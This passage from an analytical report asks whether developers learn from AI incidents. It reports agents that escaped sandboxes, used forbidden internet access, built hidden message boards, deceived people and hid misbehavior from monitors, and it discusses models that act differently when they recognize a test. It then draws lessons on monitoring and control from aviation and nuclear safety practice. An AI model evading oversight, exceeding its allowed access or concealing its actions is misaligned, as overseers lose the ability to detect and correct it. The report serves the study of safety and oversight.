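These releases don't prove that the calls to slow down were empty. A company could release a model in November that it would otherwise have released in September, or hold back a more capable one. Amodei had also written that progress would still seem fast. But the commitment is hard to check from outside, because new models would keep coming out steadily whether or not companies slowed down. BNN Bloomberg mentions in a video caption that OpenAI decided to halt a ChatGPT release over concerns about it "going rogue". A documented decision of that kind, with its cost and duration, would be better evidence of a slowdown than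 another essay.

The known pauses were short compared with the extra year or two Amodei wanted before models reached critical levels of capability. If every developer paused for eleven days at the same time and nobody made up the lost work afterwards, they would need about 33 such pauses to gain one year.

### Public opinion and attention

In October 2025, before the agent incidents, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it was reliably safe. The institute's accompanying poll found that the public generally agreed, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025).

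This poll is a useful starting point, but it can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. A pollster would have to ask the same question again, and with 1,000 people in each poll, a difference of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Agreeing with a poll question also takes little effort and doesn't show how much people care about the issue compared with jobs or prices.

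News attention is even harder to interpret. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in September that warnings about existential risk were increasingly reaching the broader public. Coverage of the July attack must have declined since then, but as with the tweets about the Office of Personnel Management breach, a decline alone wouldn't show fatigue. A better test would be whether the fifth of several similarly severe incidents got less coverage than the first. The press did not seem tired of the subject in September, when Reuters, Axios and The New York Times were all still investigating OpenAI's agents two months after the attack. But many of the episodes disclosed that month were of a new kind, involving government websites or users' private images, so they can't show how the press will treat another ordinary sandbox escape.

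### Responses to 962 earlier incidents

The longer record is less encouraging. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, up to March 2025. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the organizations responsible. The researchers found that only five of those reports were official, proactive responses by a developer or a company using the AI. Most of the others recorded what victims, legislators or other people had said, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. In the official responses, organizations said they intended to learn but didn't explain what they had learned.

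Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organization had developed and used the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The strongest public reactions often followed anonymous deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates in 2023, parents organized, police investigated, the state committed to drafting a new law, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilized because the victims had no legal remedy.

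The victim's power may also affect the response. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot produced racist messages for ordinary users, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when its AI harmed an organization. This comparison rests on very few cases, though it is consistent with the strong reaction to an attack on Hugging Face, a company with its own security team and a public voice.

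These figures call for some caution because editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and the database depends on English-language news and a few prolific contributors. Most importantly, a missing response is evidence of habituation only if people used to respond more. One example points away from habituation. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist noted that it was the third report of such a collision with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to offer the system at all. The repetition made the journalist less willing to blame the driver. Repeated failures can strengthen the case against a company if somebody keeps count and the failures are similar enough to be grouped together.

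### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the argument is about what counts as acting on an incident. Kapoor and Narayanan think that investing in controlling agents will probably do more good than investing in aligning them, and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. By that standard, cutting off internet access during training was the right kind of response, though late. Yudkowsky and Soares want the race to superintelligence to stop, so they would see the same measure as a patch that lets the race continue. Both sides could agree on the facts of OpenAI's September pause and still disagree about whether the company absorbed the warning or acted on it.

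They also disagree about how well developers can learn from failure. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and NASA rebuilt the spacecraft. The supplement argues that AI developers retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare, without knowing what went wrong inside it. OpenAI's investigation is a partial counterexample, because it traced the message boards partly to rewards in training. That suggests what to change, but it isn't the kind of understanding that NASA's engineers had of the spacecraft.

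The most important disagreement is about whether future warnings will remain visible. Kapoor and Narayanan expect capabilities to advance gradually enough that people notice dangerous behavior while it is still clumsy. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to get that chance. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may see nothing unambiguously alarming until it is too late. The events of 2026 provide little evidence about stronger agents, which are what the two sides disagree about. The 2026 agents were conspicuous and did limited damage, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan so far, but both sides expected weak agents to be clumsy.

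### What could settle it by the end of 2027

Regulators' inquiries and insurers' new exclusions will proceed, but some observations over the next year would be more informative about the narrower question of whether people are getting used to AI incidents.

| Observation | Suggests absorption | Suggests action |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets forbidden internet access during training again | A weaker response than in September, with no new evidence of safety | An equally strong response, or a weaker one with published evidence that justifies it |
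| A new model fails a safety test before release | The developer changes the test or releases the model anyway | The developer delays the release at a visible cost |
| Governments consider ways to slow AI development | More letters and statements | A working method for checking that rivals have slowed down |
| Pollsters repeat the 2025 question after further incidents | Support for restrictions falls | Support holds or rises |

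The first observation would be the most direct test, because it can be compared with the response in September 2026. The third wouldn't test only for habituation. Governments might build nothing because people have become habituated and no longer care, but also because the United States and China can't agree.

None of these would show whether warnings are becoming harder to see. The best available measure of that is how long misbehavior goes unnoticed and who finds it. OpenAI learned of three of its June cases only in August or September. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about control will look more justified if OpenAI's monitors catch most new cases within days, and less so if outsiders keep finding months-old cases in which the agents took more trouble to hide. The results may be misleading at first, because a company that searches its old records more thoroughly will find more old cases.

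A year with few incidents would be the hardest to interpret, because agents might have become better behaved, better contained, or better at hiding misbehavior. People would probably relax in any of these cases.

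## Practices that keep small failures informative

An organization that has recorded few incidents lately needs a way to tell whether it has become safer or has only stopped noticing failures. Airlines, nuclear regulators and software companies have each developed practices that help. All of these practices require giving something up, usually money, time or the chance to punish somebody, and that is hard to justify when little has gone wrong for a while.

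### Confidential reports in aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United reported the incident only within the company. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 so that such warnings would reach other airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report mistakes and hazards to it. The reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine people or suspend their licenses. AOPA, a pilots' association, describes this arrangement as a buffer between the people who report lapses and those who enforce aviation rules.

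Reporters get two kinds of protection. A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it but waives the penalty under conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no other violation in the previous five years and must have sent the report within ten days.

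Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it. They may also phone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, remove other identifying details and destroy the original. Reports they select for full analysis go into a public database.

Some alerts have led to specific fixes. In 2023, after one alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. Nobody can say how many accidents such fixes have prevented, because there is no comparable country without them. The number of reports doesn't measure safety, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistics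 based on the reports. Reports rose from about 66,000 in 2020 to 106,000 in 2023, but much of the increase probably came from the recovery in air travel after the pandemic.

ASRS has also struggled to keep up with the number of reports it receives. In or before 2018, InvestigateWest reported that ASRS's funding had been flat since 1997 while reports were reaching record numbers. Analysts read every report but fully processed only about 20%. NASA's figures show that ASRS issued about one alert for every 190 reports through 2013, but one for every 600 from 2014 to 2023. People may be reporting more minor events, or several people may be reporting the same event. The ratio would also fall if analysts had less time to spot hazards.

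### Calculating how close a reactor came to disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to measure how serious a near miss was. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program calculates the chance that an event would have led to core damage, which is when the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. An expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC adopted it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Eighteen months before that accident, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misled the operators, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, but the lesson did not reach the operators there.

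Plant operators have to report certain events to the NRC, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, an analyst can use a computer model of that specific plant, which includes failure probabilities for its equipment and staff. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed, leaves most other things at their usual probabilities, and adds up the chances of all the ways the event could still have led to core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if the total is at least one in a million. This definition is stricter than the one used so far in this report because it sets a minimum probability.

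On August 10, 2020, a windstorm cut all six outside power lines to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators supplied its safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one generator, and operators bypassed it. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) entered these facts into the model as follows:

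| What happened | How the analyst entered it |
|---|---|
| The storm cut outside power | Certain |
| Power did not return for most of a day | No recovery within 12 hours, and a 1 in 500 chance of none within 24 |
| Debris clogged a strainer, and operators bypassed it | Strainer clogged, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that operators fail to bypass it |
| Both generators kept running | Usual chance that each one fails |

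The estimated chance of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250. In the most likely scenario, which made up about 35% of the total, both generators fail, two backup cooling systems also fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

The last row of the table shows how this method differs from the way people usually judge near misses. The analyst asked how likely the generators were to keep running. A manager could easily have called the event a success because the generators ran for a day and nobody was hurt. In the experiments described earlier, people who rated a manager after a near miss mostly failed to adjust for luck in this way.

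The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. It also depends on portable pumps and generators that US plants had to buy after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Without them, the chance would have been about 1 in 130.

The method can also detect combinations of problems that each look minor. At the South Texas plant, a loose fastener left operators unable to open a relief valve by hand from November 2021 to November 2024. According to NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025), the fault added about 0.6 in a million to the chance of core damage, counting only one of the three years, as the rules require. Fires added another 0.5 in a million, and six other events and faults that overlapped with the broken valve added 1.4. The total of about 2.5 in a million made the broken valve a precursor. NRC analysts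 have to check what else was broken at the same time, whereas T-Mobile could truthfully find a different cause for each of its breaches.

The evidence that the program directs attention well is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, selected 24 for closer analysis and identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection instead of a report. Over the decade to 2024 it identified 74 precursors, and two of them, including the storm at Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the NRC takes the lack of any rising trend as a sign that plant operators' safety measures and its own oversight are working, though it is not a neutral judge of the latter.

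After the storm, the NRC analyzed eight other plants and found that none faced enough danger from a similar event to justify an emergency order. A year after the storm, the NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) described to all reactor operators the features that would reduce the risk, such as a way to bypass a clogged strainer, but it did not require them to take any action.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant shows how the NRC itself could come to tolerate a danger. In 2002, workers at the plant found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's staff had let the operator postpone an inspection by about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the company. The NRC's chairman sharply criticized that finding (ENR, *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*). Congress's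 audit agency concluded that the process for allowing the delay "lacked credibility" (GAO, 2004).

The precursor program's analysis came too late to help. Two years after the discovery, the NRC had only a preliminary analysis, which was still out for review. It later classed the event as a "significant" precursor, with at least a one in a thousand chance of core damage. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, in 1999 the NRC had closed the office that first ran the program, though the program continued in another office. The NRC had also cut other work on learning from events, and it had not properly assessed the effects of these changes.

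Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that a presidential order requires the NRC to revise its inspection program. If the revised program finds fewer problems because inspectors look less, the precursor count will fall and the industry will seem safer.

### Error budgets and blameless reviews

Software companies can't investigate every brief outage, so some decide beforehand how much failure they will accept. Google popularized this approach, called an error budget, in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time over four weeks, its budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 40 minutes. Developers may release new features while some of the budget is left. Once they have used it up, they stop all releases except urgent repairs and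 security fixes until the service is back within its target.

A budget counts small failures together. Ten outages of four minutes each would use up the whole budget, even if none of them seemed worth a meeting. Google's sample policy also requires a review after any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes in this example.

In a blameless review, the people involved write down what happened, what they knew at each point and why their actions made sense to them. They then assign repairs to named owners. The review doesn't look for a culprit, because people who expect punishment leave things out. Aviation offers pilots similar protection in exchange for candor. Under both systems, some careless people will escape punishment.

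The evidence that these practices work comes mostly from the companies that use them. Google's services are reliable, but its money and skilled engineers could also explain that, and nobody has tested error budgets by randomly assigning them to some companies and not others. Google does describe one case of habituation. An internal system called Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that depended on it, and those services failed when Chubby did. Google therefore began shutting Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised, accepting a small outage to find out which teams had come to assume it would always work.

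Error budgets fail when managers won't enforce them. A team that has used up its budget just before an important launch has a strong incentive to ask for an exception or an easier target. NASA similarly waived its launch constraint on the O-rings repeatedly. Blameless reviews can deteriorate less noticeably, as staff fill in the template but nobody makes the repairs.

### Independent investigations

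An outside investigator can question an explanation that everyone inside an organization finds convenient. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, can't fine anyone or write regulations, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid a written account of what caused an accident than they do after a data breach.

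Outsiders corrected important mistakes in several of the cases described earlier, including NASA's reading of its O-ring data and Microsoft's explanation for its stolen key. But a government can also end an investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the Microsoft breach, was examining Chinese intrusions into American phone companies when the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

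METR proposed a similar practice for AI on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved to see whether the behavior recurs. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of that data to see how the model's behavior changed.

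*If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why so much access might be necessary. As in the earlier example of the deleted database, the same action can come from a misunderstanding or a deliberate breach, and the two need different fixes. Suppose an agent runs a forbidden command and the developer blocks that command. The block is enough if the agent misunderstood its task, but an agent deliberately evading a limit would look for a way around it.

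OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment of the attack, but METR's review that summer covered only part of what it had proposed:

| Question in METR's proposal | METR's review of the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning develop? | Covered |
| Did the agents deceive people or work together? | Covered |
| Which training produced the behavior? | Excluded |
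| Would the planned repairs address the cause? | Excluded |

Developers have accepted other kinds of outside review. METR's *Updates* lists three-week tests of the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports. These are useful checks on safeguards and claims, but they don't trace a particular incident to its cause.

METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Money may not be the main obstacle, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly for this kind of work. Developers also legitimately worry about security. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A similar theft would be much more serious if the stolen key gave access to an unreleased model.

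### What AI developers could borrow

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, argued in *The Atlantic* that leading AI developers should operate more like airlines and nuclear plants, with detailed planning and several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a catastrophe. He blamed the recent incidents on a way of working that put speed and flexibility first, according to AFPBB News' *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026).

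Those industries had stable designs, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. This is a problem for the NRC's method, because a failure rate measured on one model may be wrong for the next. AI developers also lack a long accident record, but the NRC had no long record of core damage either. It adopted precursor analysis partly because such accidents were too rare to count, and it relied on the records of individual parts instead.

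Its analysts also manage with poor data. They had no good failure rates for the portable equipment at Duane Arnold, so they assumed it was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. Changing that multiplier to two lowered the final estimate by 3%, and changing it to ten raised the estimate by 57%. That uncertainty was large, but it didn't change the conclusion that the event was serious.

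AI developers could start with the parts that outlast any one model, such as sandboxes, monitors and on-call staff. Suppose an agent has escaped and will do serious harm unless a monitor flags it and staff then stop it. If the monitor catches 90% of such agents and staff act on half of its alerts, the chance of harm is

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation would be useful even with rough estimates. An escape that ended harmlessly would still be recorded as having had a 55% chance of causing harm, so nobody could file it as a success. The developer could also see that getting staff to act on more alerts would help more than improving the monitor. A monitor that caught 99% of escaped agents would lower the chance of harm only to about 50%, whereas staff who acted on 90% of alerts would lower it to 19%.

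The harder problem is that a model, unlike a pump, may recognize when it is being tested. Robinson warned that models are getting better at this and might act differently in real use. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaving agents in tests might therefore catch far fewer in real use, so a developer should treat the calculated risk as a minimum. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) avoids such estimates and grades incidents by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people. These grades are a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but they can't be added up, so they wouldn't reveal a group of small overlapping faults like the one at South Texas.

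An error budget would be the easiest of these practices to adopt, because a developer can set one without outside help. The developer could decide, for example, that a second unexplained escape within a month stops all tests of that kind until somebody finds the cause. When OpenAI paused training in September, it put off deciding what was safe enough until later, when it would be under pressure to restart. But an error budget suits only failures that people can detect and whose worst outcome is tolerable. Users notice an outage, but nobody may notice an agent that hides what it did, so a team could stay within its budget by monitoring less. A single case of concealment should probably trigger an investigation even if the team is within its budget.

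Confidential reporting is harder to transfer to AI. Removing names protects a pilot because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a report about agents that turned a package server into a message board could identify one company and perhaps one team. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also protects people mainly from the regulator, while an AI researcher may be more afraid of their employer, especially after OpenAI fired three safety staff. An AI version would need legal protection against dismissal and a recipient with no power to punish. It might have helped in late May, when one team at OpenAI saw the message board but the security leaders did not hear about it. Even then, someone on that team would have had to think it was worth reporting.

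AI companies could find it easier to supervise one another if there are few of them. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that they are hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness pressures the rest to follow, and suggests learning from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. After Three Mile Island, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers from other plants to inspect each member and gives the ratings privately to that member's managers. But most of those companies had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing their weaknesses to a visitor from another company. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visitor might learn a training method worth billions, so independent investigators are probably more realistic.

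Speed remains a problem for any of these practices. The NRC took almost seven months to finish its analysis of Duane Arnold, and an AI developer might replace the model under investigation in that time. The findings could still apply to the next model if its training included the same cause of misbehavior, such as the rewards that encouraged OpenAI's agents to build message boards.
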